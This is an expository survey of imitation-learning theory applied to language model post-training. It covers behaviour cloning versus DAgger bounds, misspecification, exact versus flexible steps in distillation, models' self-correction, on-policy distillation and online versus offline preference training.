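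The linear bound requires both a forgiving task and a low error rate in the learner's own states. A small $u$ does not help behaviour cloning if the learner performs badly after leaving the expert's states, because the expert is not there to take over. DAgger's extra data is also no help if no one could recover from the mistakes. DAgger may also have a higher error rate than behaviour cloning, because it has to fit the expert's actions in a wider and more unusual set of states.

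When only the final result counts, $u$ measures how much a mistake lowers an expert's chance of finishing successfully, so it is at most 1. Suppose an expert would always succeed alone and could fix any flawed solution nine times in ten. Then $u=0.1$, and over 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.001 per step, the chance of failure is at most 10% instead of 63%.

These derivations do not depend on where the reward comes from, so they apply equally to a checker and a learned judge. The kind of task can still matter by changing $u$, since a wrong sign in an equation may be much harder to recover from than an odd adjective in a story.

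For tasks without recovery, Rajaraman and colleagues proved that asking the expert more questions does not help in the worst case. With $N$ expert demonstrations and $S$ possible states, there are tasks where every learner falls short of the expert by on the order of $SH^2/N$, even if it can question the expert during its own attempts. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate. They also showed that the shortfall can grow as $H^{3/2}$ instead of $H^2$ if the learner has advance knowledge of where each action leads and the expert always acts the same way in a given state. Language models meet the first condition, since the next state is the current text plus one token. However, $S$ would then count every possible text, so the bound is too large to be useful.

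### When the horizon factor disappears

Foster, Block and Misra challenged the classical account in 2024. They started from the number of demonstrations instead of a fixed error rate per step, and counted a policy as wrong if it departed from the expert at any point in a run.

The argument is simplest for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's. Consider a candidate that departs from the expert somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs. A single demonstration fails to expose it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent demonstrations all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any candidate this bad fits all the demonstrations is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates. Setting this chance to a small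 value $\delta$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The bound does not depend on the horizon $H$. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, a policy that fits all the data departs from the expert in at most 0.17% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If only the final result counts, the loss is also at most 0.17%. If every step earns a point, the loss is at most $0.0017H$, which grows linearly with the horizon even without DAgger.

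The classical bound holds for any given error rate. But if the learner uses the same rule at every step, longer demonstrations give it more examples of that rule, so its error rate per step can fall as the task gets longer.

Experts who vary their actions need a more general argument, which uses the logarithmic loss. This is the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, and it adds up the negative logarithms of the token probabilities. The sum equals the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so training fits whole answers even though it processes them token by token. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate the resulting theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

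$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the trained policy's distribution over whole answers and the expert's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. For any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, the trained policy's average score is at most $D$ below the expert's. With the same million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, $D$ is at most 0.058 at any length.

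The result requires that the set of candidates not grow too quickly with the horizon. Language models use the same weights to compute every token, which helps control this growth. If the expert could follow a separate rule at each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $H$, and the loss would again be quadratic when every step earns a point. This is why the theorem does not contradict Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound.

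Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, online imitation methods such as DAgger, in which the learner consults the expert during training, cannot improve on behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. They ran experiments on standard control tasks, where length made little difference to the loss, and on language generation, where a model learned to produce strings of correctly matched brackets. They took the results as support for the theory. The bracket task tests the favourable case, because matched brackets follow a simple rule that such a model can represent.

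### An expert the model cannot represent

The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's policy. When it cannot, the learner is misspecified. For example, a small model cannot reproduce everything in a much larger model's answers, and a student cannot copy a teacher that relies on information the student does not have.

Rohatgi and colleagues showed that this makes the error depend on the horizon $H$ again. If the best policy available to the learner has a squared distance of $m$ from the expert, then on some tasks next-token training returns a policy whose squared distance is on the order of $Hm$, however much data it has. With $m=0.0001$ and $H=1{,}000$, the squared distance could rise to about 0.1 (ignoring constant factors). The distance itself, which bounds the loss in quality, would rise from 0.01 to about 0.32.

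A small example shows how training can pass over a good policy. Suppose that 0.1% of the expert's answers consist of 1,000 tokens in an unusual style, and that training must choose between two policies:

- Policy A matches the expert except in the unusual answers, where it gives each token one tenth of the expert's probability.
- Policy B handles the unusual style perfectly, but every answer contains one decisive token to which it gives a probability of only 0.2, where the expert is certain.

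Policy A's average extra loss is $0.001\times1{,}000\times\log 10\approx2.3$, and policy B's is $-\log 0.2\approx1.6$. Minimizing the loss therefore selects policy B, which gets the decisive token wrong 80% of the time, over policy A, which differs from the expert in only 0.1% of answers. If the answers had 100 tokens, policy A's extra loss would be 0.23 and it would be selected instead. The logarithmic loss increases with every token to which a policy assigns low probability, so a long passage that the model cannot imitate can add more loss than a single token that determines whether the answer is right.

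This suggests a reason to train on a model's own answers that applies even if its mistakes don't lead to unfamiliar states. External answers may contain long stretches that the model can imitate only poorly, and much of the training goes toward imitating them. By definition, the model can represent the policy that produced its own answers. Selecting the best of these answers changes the distribution, but the model could still write every answer selected.

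Rohatgi and colleagues also studied whether a better algorithm could avoid the growth with $H$. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid it. A method called the $\rho$-estimator keeps the squared distance within a constant multiple of $m$, but it must compare every pair of candidates on whole sequences, which is impractical for large models. The researchers proved that if each step has its own parameters, any method that adds up separate losses for each token has growth proportional to $H$ in the worst case. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they also showed that no efficient algorithm can do much better for a simplified class of language models.

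The per-token barrier also applies to some online methods, including one that trains a separate policy for each step in order, on the states that the earlier policies produce. Sampling from the learner does not always avoid it. But the proof uses a task in which the best available policy is extremely close to the expert, with $m=2^{-H}$. When $H$ is 1,000, even a thousandfold increase would be too small to notice in practice. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it is not evidence of large losses in real training.

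*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested control tasks in which the learner sees only part of what its expert sees. It varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and measured how much worse than optimal the learner was, after adjusting for the horizon and for the learner's average error in predicting actions. The paper contrasts its results with earlier experiments on similar tasks, where the learner could represent the expert and the horizon had a weak effect. It concludes that misspecification, meaning the learner's inability to represent the expert, may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than a shortage of demonstrations. DAgger performed best in all of the paper's tasks.

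A misspecified learner, one that cannot represent its expert, can still avoid quadratic loss. Spencer and colleagues show that if such a learner never visits any state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, behaviour cloning loses at most $CuH\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon H^2$ if that is smaller. With 1,000 steps, an error rate of 0.0001, $u=2$ and $C=5$, the limit is 1 point instead of 100. If the learner reaches states the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite, leaving only the $\varepsilon H^2$ limit. Training a language model on external solutions that contain no mistakes could put it in that position, while solutions that include mistakes and corrections would lower $C$.

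### Advantages that do not depend on length

Online imitation can also help a misspecified learner when the task has only one step. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this as a separate advantage from the accumulation of errors. It studies on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores each token. Take a prompt with two right answers and one wrong answer, and a student that can represent only a narrow policy and an even one:

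| Answer | Teacher | Narrow policy | Even policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, first method | 0.4995 | 0.98 | 1/3 |
| Right, second method | 0.4995 | 0.01 | 1/3 |
| Wrong | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1/3 |

Behaviour cloning samples answers from the teacher and penalises the student for giving them low probability. The average loss is 2.31 for the narrow policy and 1.10 for the even one, so training favours the even policy, which is wrong a third of the time. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages $\log(\text{student probability}/\text{teacher probability})$ over the student's own answers. The reverse KL is 0.64 for the narrow policy and 1.67 for the even one, so training favours the narrow policy, which is right 99% of the time. No error has accumulated, because the whole answer is a single choice (a horizon of one). *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026)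 cites related work that found a limit on what a misspecified learner can learn from fixed demonstrations, also at a horizon of one.

Noise in the demonstrations can also undo the favourable result, even if the learner can represent the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that learning from fixed demonstrations can become exponentially harder as the horizon $H$ grows, once the noise level exceeds roughly $1/H$, or about one in a thousand for a 1,000-token answer. One of its experiments, on grade-school mathematics problems, raised the expert's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. On-policy distillation did better than supervised fine-tuning, although the student could represent the expert. This mechanism depends on length, but it comes from errors in the training data rather than the learner's own mistakes.

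### From demonstrations to preference pairs

These theorems all concern demonstrations or step-by-step advice from an expert, whereas Li and Khashabi trained on preference pairs, so the theory applies to their results only by analogy. The analogy is partly sound, because covariate shift can also affect preference training. Training on external answers changes how the model behaves after text it might never write, while self-generated answers contain text it does write.

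The analogy is weaker on what the model learns in those states. In DAgger, the expert gives the right action in every state the learner reaches. A self-generated preference pair has one label for two whole answers, both of which may be wrong. The label does not show which step of the worse answer failed or how to recover from it. Li and Khashabi also sampled every self-generated answer from the starting model, so their data did not include answers from later versions of the policy, which might reach new states.

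DPO's loss differs from the losses in these theorems as well. It applies a nonlinear function to a whole answer's log probability, so it is not a sum of token losses, and Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier does not apply directly. It also rewards change relative to the reference model, so a policy can lower the loss while still favoring the worse answer. Suppose the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 0.01 and the worse one 0.50, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.25. DPO now ranks the pair correctly, but the policy still writes the worse answer more than twelve times as often as the better one.

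The analogy would become exact under a different procedure. The current policy would write part of an answer and propose the next token. A labeller would compare this token with the expert's choice, judging each by how the answer would turn out if the expert finished it. The policy would train on many such comparisons, then write new partial answers, and the process would repeat. If the final policy chose the expert's token in all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states it visited, the recoverability proof would apply unchanged, and the loss would be at most $uH\varepsilon$. This procedure is DAgger with comparisons in place of direct advice. On-policy distillation is closer to this procedure than ordinary preference training is, because the teacher scores every token.

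### The prediction about length

If compounding errors explain the advantage of self-generated data, the advantage should grow with answer length, at least at first. Suppose a model trained on external data has an error rate of 0.001 per token, training on self-generated data halves that rate, and any error makes the answer wrong.

| Tokens | Failures, external data | Failures, self-generated data | Difference |
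|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 4.6 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 23.9 points |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 91.8% | 7.5 points |

The difference peaks near 1,400 tokens, then shrinks because both models fail on most very long answers. A test that included only very short and very long answers could miss the effect.

Li and Khashabi's length test, though weak, found no such growth. That result is easier to explain by a mismatch between the model and the external data, since the one-step example shows that such a mismatch can hurt performance at any length. Foster and colleagues' theorem would also predict this result if the model could represent the process that produced the external answers, but then self-generated data would have no general advantage to explain.

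Token count may also be a poor measure of the horizon, because departing from the expert adds to the loss only at some steps. A 2,000-token proof with five steps that must be right may behave like a task with a horizon of 5.

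## Steps that must be exact and steps that can vary

A wrong token does more damage when more of the later text relies on it. Suppose a model is solving $3(x-4)=15$ and expands the left side as $3x+12$. Even if every later step is correct, the answer will be 1 instead of 9. But a model writing a story can call a lane "winding" or "narrow", and the next sentence can follow from either word.

In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Kacuila and colleagues (2026) built a theory on this contrast. They call a step a bridge if the next token must be exact and a garden if it can vary. They study distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher model.

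### The cost of one forced token

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to predict each token after text that the teacher wrote. When the student works alone, it continues from its own text. Exposure bias is the difference in how well it imitates the teacher in the two situations:

$$\text{EB}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{student}}[\ell(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}[\ell(s)]$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, and $\ell(s)$ is the student's imitation loss at that point, measured as the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Exposure bias is the drop in quality that covariate shift causes in generated text.

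To find how much each step contributes, Wang and colleagues imagine that the teacher writes the whole answer except for one token. At a chosen point $s$ they force the token $a$, and the teacher carries on from there. They call this the single-override policy. The proof behind DAgger uses a similar device, in which the learner acts once and the expert then takes over. The sensitivity of the step to that token is

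$$\kappa(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\pi_T(a'\mid s)\,Q(s,a')$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $Q(s,a)$ is the student's expected total imitation loss over the answer if $a$ comes next. The sum is the same loss when the teacher picks the token itself.

A two-step example shows the calculation. The first step is a choice between two tokens, and the second is whatever comes next.

| | Operator in a derivation | Adjective in a story |
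|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability for the rarer token | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Student's probability for that token | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Student's next loss after the usual token | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Student's next loss after the rarer token | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Sensitivity $\kappa$ to the rarer token | 1.96 | 0.012 |
| Exposure bias | 0.08 | 0.003 |

For the operator, the average loss at the second step is $0.98\times0.10+0.02\times2.10=0.14$ when the teacher chooses the token. Forcing the rarer token raises it to 2.10, so $\kappa=1.96$. When the student chooses, the average is $0.90\times0.10+0.10\times2.10=0.30$, which is 0.16 higher. The loss at the first step is the same either way, so the average over both steps rises by 0.08. The student departs much further from the teacher on the adjective (0.30) than on the operator (0.08), but the operator adds about 27 times as much exposure bias.

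For longer answers, Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit. Writing $\Delta(a\mid s)$ for the student's probability minus the teacher's, it is

$$\text{EB}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{teacher}}\Big[\sum_a|\kappa(a\mid s)|\,|\Delta(a\mid s)|+C\Big(\sum_a|\Delta(a\mid s)|\Big)^2\Big]$$

The proof works with the absolute value of $\kappa$, but the paper omits it and assumes that $\kappa$ is never negative. Because $\kappa$ averages to zero under the teacher's own probabilities, some of its values must be negative unless all are zero.

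The limit is an average over steps, so it splits into a part for exact steps, whose total sensitivity exceeds a threshold, and a part for flexible steps, which are all the others. In the exact part, a few dangerous tokens dominate the sum, and the student does best by avoiding them. No single token matters much in the flexible part, where the student does best by matching the teacher's whole range of choices.

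The form of the limit is useful, but its numerical value is too large to be, because the constant $C$ grows with the square of the answer's length and with $1/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $\beta$ is at most 0.00001, so $1/\beta^2$ is at least ten billion. Sensitivity also measures imitation rather than correctness, so if the student copied the teacher perfectly after a wrong sign, $\kappa$ would be zero but the answer would still be wrong.

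### One token or the whole distribution

Wang and colleagues developed the theory to explain why a weighted mixture of hard and soft labels produced better students than soft labels alone, even though soft labels carry more information. A hard label is a single token that the teacher sampled, and a soft label gives the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. Students trained on the mixture imitated the teacher less well on the teacher's text but better on text they generated themselves.

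One proposed explanation is that hard labels help at exact steps and soft labels help at flexible ones. If the teacher gives a plus sign a probability of 0.98, nearly every hard label is a plus sign, and the student learns to write a plus sign there almost every time. A student trained on soft labels may leave too much probability on the minus sign. With unlimited data and a student able to represent the teacher, both kinds of label would lead to the same policy. The effect therefore depends on limited data or limited student capacity.

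In one test, a Qwen2.5 teacher with 7 billion parameters trained a student with 3 billion. The student's average score on four reasoning benchmarks was 52.5 with hard labels, 51.9 with soft labels and 55.2 with the best mixture. A version that gave hard labels more weight where the teacher was confident scored 53.8. Reversing that rule lowered the score to 51.8, which suggests that it matters which steps get which labels. But a control that adjusted the spread of the student's predictions equally at every step reached 54.5, so most of the gain does not require distinguishing exact steps from flexible ones.

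For the same pair of models, a student trained on the teacher's text with a simple fixed mixture also scored 1.43% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with soft labels on data that included its own text. Each training step was 9.7 times faster (15.24 seconds instead of 147.83) because the student did not have to generate text. But in the other three comparisons, training on self-generated text produced the better student.

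| Teacher and student | Teacher's text, mixed labels | Some student text, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 53.5 | 52.8 |
| Llama, 8B to 1B | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 48.0 | 49.5 |

The comparison also put self-generated text at a disadvantage, because that baseline used the student's own answers only about 30% of the time and the teacher's answers otherwise. Using mixed labels on the same blend of text raised the scores again, to 27.8, 55.9 and 50.2 in the last three rows. Changing the labels and changing the text seem to fix partly different problems.

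### Exact steps in stories, flexible steps in proofs

Li and Khashabi found that self-generated data helped in mathematics and coding but not in creative writing. This could be because checkable tasks consist of exact steps and subjective tasks of flexible ones, though that division may be too simple. Small departures from the training text do little harm at flexible steps, but at exact steps they lead to text the student handles badly, and the student's own answers contain such text.

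However, checkable tasks and open-ended tasks both contain steps that must be exact and steps that can vary. Someone writing a proof can use "hence" or "so", and a programmer can choose among many variable names. A detective story fails if the left-handed suspect signs a letter with the right hand in the last chapter.

Wang and colleagues' own data includes such a case. Computing $\kappa$ exactly is infeasible for a real language model, so they wrote scripts that generate artificial dialogue, mathematics and code from a vocabulary of 64 tokens. The dialogue and mathematics scripts each have four exact choices and two flexible ones. In the dialogue script, the exact choices include the recipient of a message and the time of a meeting, and the flexible ones concern tone. Mixed labels gave the lowest exposure bias in all three domains.

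These scripts cannot show which kind of task has more exact steps, because the researchers fixed the numbers in advance and defined the exact region as the most sensitive 20% of steps in every domain. The link between exact steps and checkability is therefore an inference.

A test would have to estimate how sensitive real answers are to changes in single tokens. Researchers would pick random points in solutions, programs, stories and recommendations, and swap one token for another that is plausible under the model. A strong model would then finish both versions many times, and the difference in average score would measure how much the swap hurt the answer. If the theory explains Li and Khashabi's pattern, harmful swaps should be more common in mathematics and code, and self-generated data should help most on the prompts where they are common.

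The most informative prompts would be checkable or have many exact steps, but not both. A detective story has many exact steps, but judging it is subjective. A multiple-choice question about a fact is checkable but has few exact steps. If self-generated data helped with the story but not the question, exact steps would explain the benefit better than checkability. The near-tie between PPO and DPO on MMLU, which mostly tests recall, is weak evidence for that explanation.

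### Whether a model can repair its own mistakes

Even in a step that must be exact, an error is harmless if the model can go back and fix it. In ordinary generation, the model can't delete a token, so a wrong sign stays in the text it continues from. It can only add a correction, which suits a worked solution better than a poem. A reasoning model has more chance to recover, because it can abandon a line of working before it writes the answer.

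Self-repair would lower the chance of failure the same way an expert's repairs do in the DAgger proof, except that the model has to fix its own mistakes.

Models without reasoning training seldom do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Told by a user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model politely corrects it. After the same statement in its own answer, it stops as if nothing were wrong. Tsui measured this blind spot as

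$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy after an error in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average blind spot across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not begin to without the added word.

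These errors were planted, and natural ones are harder to catch. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the models as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Models may lack the knowledge to recognize most real mistakes. Prompting them for a second look can also lead them to change correct answers to incorrect ones.

Tsui traced the blind spot to training data by counting words such as "wait", "but" and "however". The median example has none of these words in ordinary fine-tuning datasets, but 30 and 170 in two datasets of reasoning-model output. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction cut the blind spot by 76.0%. UltraFeedback, the external dataset in Li and Khashabi's main comparison, has a median of zero. The models they started with were not reasoning models, so the answers those models generated probably contained few corrections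 too. Neither source is likely to have taught the models to recover from errors, so self-repair probably does not explain the difference between the two.

Reasoning models recover far better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open models at five points in their reasoning. Some interruptions were harmless, such as a paraphrase, while others inserted random characters, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. Each model then continued eight times, and they counted a recovery if at least five attempts reached the right answer. Recovery was nearly perfect in most cases, though weaker in small models and after early interruptions.

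Expressing doubt seems to help models recover from errors. Phrases such as "let me check" often preceded a recovery, and paraphrasing that removed them lowered accuracy even though the content stayed the same. Recovering from noise or false statements sometimes more than tripled the length of the working. The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so it shows recovery from planted errors only on problems within the models' ability.

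Models recover less reliably when a misleading thought comes at the start of their working than when it comes later. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) began the working with an unhelpful thought, and von Recum and colleagues report that models struggled to recover from misleading openings. The written working also may not show whether a model has recovered. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models often gave a correct final answer even though an injected error had corrupted the working before it.

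Detecting an error does not guarantee that it can be fixed. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on models' internal activations. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time. A classifier given only the text did so 59% of the time. The models' stated confidence hardly differed, at 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for incorrect ones. Yuan and colleagues could not use the internal signal to fix the errors it detected.

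Models can learn to recover from mistakes without training on their own. Four of von Recum and colleagues' nine models were small ones trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. That reasoning is external data, but it includes the doubts, wrong turns and corrections that polished solutions leave out.

### A teacher for the student's own text

On-policy distillation trains the student in exactly the situations it reaches. It is the closest relative of DAgger among common ways to train language models. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each round has four steps:

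1. The student writes an answer, or part of one.
2. The teacher reads that text once and computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. Each token receives a penalty equal to the logarithm of the student's probability minus the logarithm of the teacher's.
4. An update makes heavily penalised tokens less likely, and the next round starts with the new student.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is $\log 10\approx2.3$. If both gave it 0.5, the penalty is zero. The average penalty over the student's text is the reverse KL divergence. DAgger differs in that its expert names the right action and its training set keeps the examples from every earlier round.

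Scoring each token separately can locate the exact step where an answer goes wrong. Thinking Machines gives an example in which a teacher model scores a student model's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher penalized the tokens that began a misleading line of thought most heavily. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text.

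Thinking Machines first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 external solutions, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with fine-tuning alone would have taken about 2 million solutions and between 9 and 30 times as much computation. In the Qwen team's own figures, which Thinking Machines reproduces, on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning from a similar starting point reached 67.6% in 17,920.

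These savings in computation are compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that self-generated text took nearly ten times as long per training step. Wang and colleagues ran every method for the same number of passes over the data, whereas Thinking Machines estimated the total computation needed to reach a given score. A step that takes ten times as much computation still reduces the total if it replaces a hundred ordinary steps.

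### Where the teacher's advice fails

Unlike DAgger's expert, a language model teacher has its own covariate shift, because the student's text can be unlike anything the teacher would write.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured the effect by letting a teacher finish answers that a weaker student had begun. As the student's part grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell quickly towards the student's. This is close to a direct measurement of recoverability, since an expert takes over after the learner's mistakes. Some of the fall is inevitable, because a teacher that takes over at the last token can change nothing, but its speed suggests that early mistakes in mathematics are often hard even for a better model to undo.

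The value of feedback fell with position too. A student that received feedback on only the first 30% of its tokens did about as well as one that received it on all of them, while a student that received it on only the last 30% barely learned. The paper therefore weights each token by 1 minus the share of the models' total disagreement that came before it. If the disagreements over an answer add up to 40 and those before a certain token add up to 10, that token's weight is 0.75. The weighting mainly speeds up learning. For a 4-billion-parameter student, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.9 points after ten training steps, but by only 1.7 points at the end of training.

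In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher's predictions were highly uncertain on incorrect student answers, even though the penalties shrank towards the end of an answer. They call this problem teacher unanchoring. A small penalty late in an answer may therefore reflect only the teacher's uncertainty.

In one method, the student writes until it chooses a token outside the teacher's list of most likely tokens. The teacher replaces that token and keeps writing until it produces one on the student's list, and then the student resumes. When a 30-billion-parameter teacher trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on mathematics, the method raised average accuracy by 3.28 points over plain on-policy distillation.

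In tasks with many turns, such as searching the web or running code, the mismatch can grow from turn to turn. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off: histories the student produced are more relevant to it, but the teacher's guidance may be worse on them than on histories the teacher produced. The paper's method replays a recorded teacher history and has the student write only the next turn, choosing early turns more often. It did better than ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics when the teacher was much stronger than the student, and about equally well in search tasks, where the teacher's guidance stayed reliable. It was also at least four times faster per attempt.

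Both remedies put text the student didn't write back into the training data. The best source of text therefore depends on the teacher as well as the student. Using only the student's own text is best only while the teacher's feedback on it is still reliable.

### Self-generated text without a teacher

A much simpler method trains on the student's own text with no feedback on individual tokens. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* to try to get reasoning models to write less without losing accuracy. At each step, the current model answered a set of mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct answers of at most 3,500 tokens and trained the model on those with ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

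For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average answer shrank from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. If every token had carried the same risk of a fatal error, this cut should have raised accuracy sharply. The result fits the idea that most tokens in a long answer do not have to be exact, although the shorter answers may also have lost some useful checking.

The researchers then tested how fresh the data had to be. In the comparison run, a 7-billion-parameter model generated enough answers for 50 training steps, trained on that fixed set, and repeated the cycle seven times. Its answers became only modestly shorter and its accuracy fell substantially, whereas the version trained on fresh answers kept its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues call the fixed sets off-policy, although the same model had generated them a little earlier. The experiment shows that self-generated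 data can become outdated quickly, but does not compare it with external data.

The method is free of rewards only in the sense that its loss contains no reward term. Discarding wrong and overlong answers has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0 and the others a reward of 1, and Zhao and colleagues derive the method from reinforcement learning this way. Although the model wrote all the text, the method still needed an answer key to select which text to train on.

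## What a checker adds to the model's own attempts

The fine-tuning method that shortened reasoning models' answers needed an answer key to select which answers to train on. Most preference training has no answer key, so it uses a reward model trained on human preferences instead. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues point out a puzzle with this approach in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). All of the reward model's information about those preferences came from the original data, and sampling new answers from the policy adds none, because processing data cannot add information about its source (the data-processing inequality). Training the policy directly on the original preferences should therefore work at least as well as using a reward model.

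### Two routes to one policy

One way to train on human preferences is to apply DPO to them directly. Another is to fit a reward model to them, then use reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest reward after a penalty for departing from the reference model. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy if each finds its exact optimum and the reward model can express the same set of judgements as the policy's log probabilities. This holds regardless of how many preference pairs there are or which answers they contain.

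Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that $\beta=1$ and that people prefer A in 80 of 100 comparisons.

- DPO raises A and lowers B until $\sigma(\log\rho(A)-\log\rho(B))=0.8$. This requires A to be four times as likely as B, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2.
- The reward model fits the same comparisons with a reward difference of $\log 4\approx1.39$. Reinforcement learning then multiplies each reference probability by $e$ to the power of its reward, which again makes A four times as likely as B.

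Even if the policy generated a thousand more answers, the reward model would still score A 1.39 higher. If the true preference for A is 75% and the 100 comparisons overstated it, no amount of sampling will reveal the error.

A similar result applies to imitation. A method called SPIN trains on pairs in which the expert's answer is ranked above the model's own. Swamy and colleagues show that in a simple linear version, the average update is exactly that of supervised fine-tuning. The model's own answers contribute nothing on average because the model's probabilities sum to 1.

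### The summarisation experiments

The theory predicts that online and offline training will perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues tested this on a summarisation task with Pythia, a family of small open models, using DPO with the same settings for both. Offline training used human-labelled pairs of summaries that various policies had written. For online training, they started from the same model as the policy and fitted a reward model to those pairs. The policy then wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new pair.

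Online training scored 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. The gap stayed about the same with less human data. A second pass over the human pairs did not close it, so the number of updates was not the cause. Online training also did better on a measure that did not use GPT-4o and instead combined fit to the human preferences with divergence from the reference model.

"Online" here means one round of sampling, not continual refreshing. The experiment therefore resembles Li and Khashabi's comparison of external with self-generated pairs, except that the source of the labels changes too. The model's own answers helped a great deal with summaries, which are not strictly checkable, so the result does not fit a simple division between checkable and subjective tasks.

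### Rival explanations

Tang and colleagues concluded that a policy learns more from answers it is likely to write. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why sampling helps, since the labels on those answers come from the old data. They add that, given a reward model, you could in principle compute the best policy without sampling from it. The second objection is weaker in practice because no one can do that calculation over every possible summary.

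Another explanation is that DPO on fixed data cannot keep the policy close to the reference model on answers outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But they used the same form of penalty in both kinds of training, and earlier work found that adding an explicit penalty to offline DPO did not fully close the gap.

The researchers also tested whether extra samples make it easier to find a good policy, even without adding information. Similarly, filling in more squares of a Sudoku makes it easier to solve, although the original clues already determine the solution. The researchers sampled and labelled summaries for additional texts, which nearly tripled the online training set but barely changed the win rate.

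Online training can improve on DPO even without varied data. The researchers tested this because a reward model might make better use of varied data than a policy does, which could have explained the gain. They built a narrow dataset from the starting policy's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, and trained a policy on it with DPO. A round of online training still improved that policy.

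In the same experiment, when the offline data also came from the starting policy, online training from that policy did only about as well as offline training. The researchers expected this, since the two procedures used similar summaries and differed mainly in the source of the labels. But the result suggests that much of the first round's advantage in the main experiment came from matching the data to the policy, not from the reward model.

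Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Swamy and colleagues found that a model giving one score to a whole summary predicted held-out human preferences better than one that added up token log probabilities, as a policy does. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. But this does not explain why two models with the same starting point and data differ even on familiar examples.

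### When judging is easier than writing

Their preferred explanation is the generation-verification gap, the amount by which producing a good answer is harder than recognising one. In a maze, recognising a good path only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn in every cell. If the same holds for summaries, a limited set of preferences may be enough to learn a good judge but not to learn a good policy directly.

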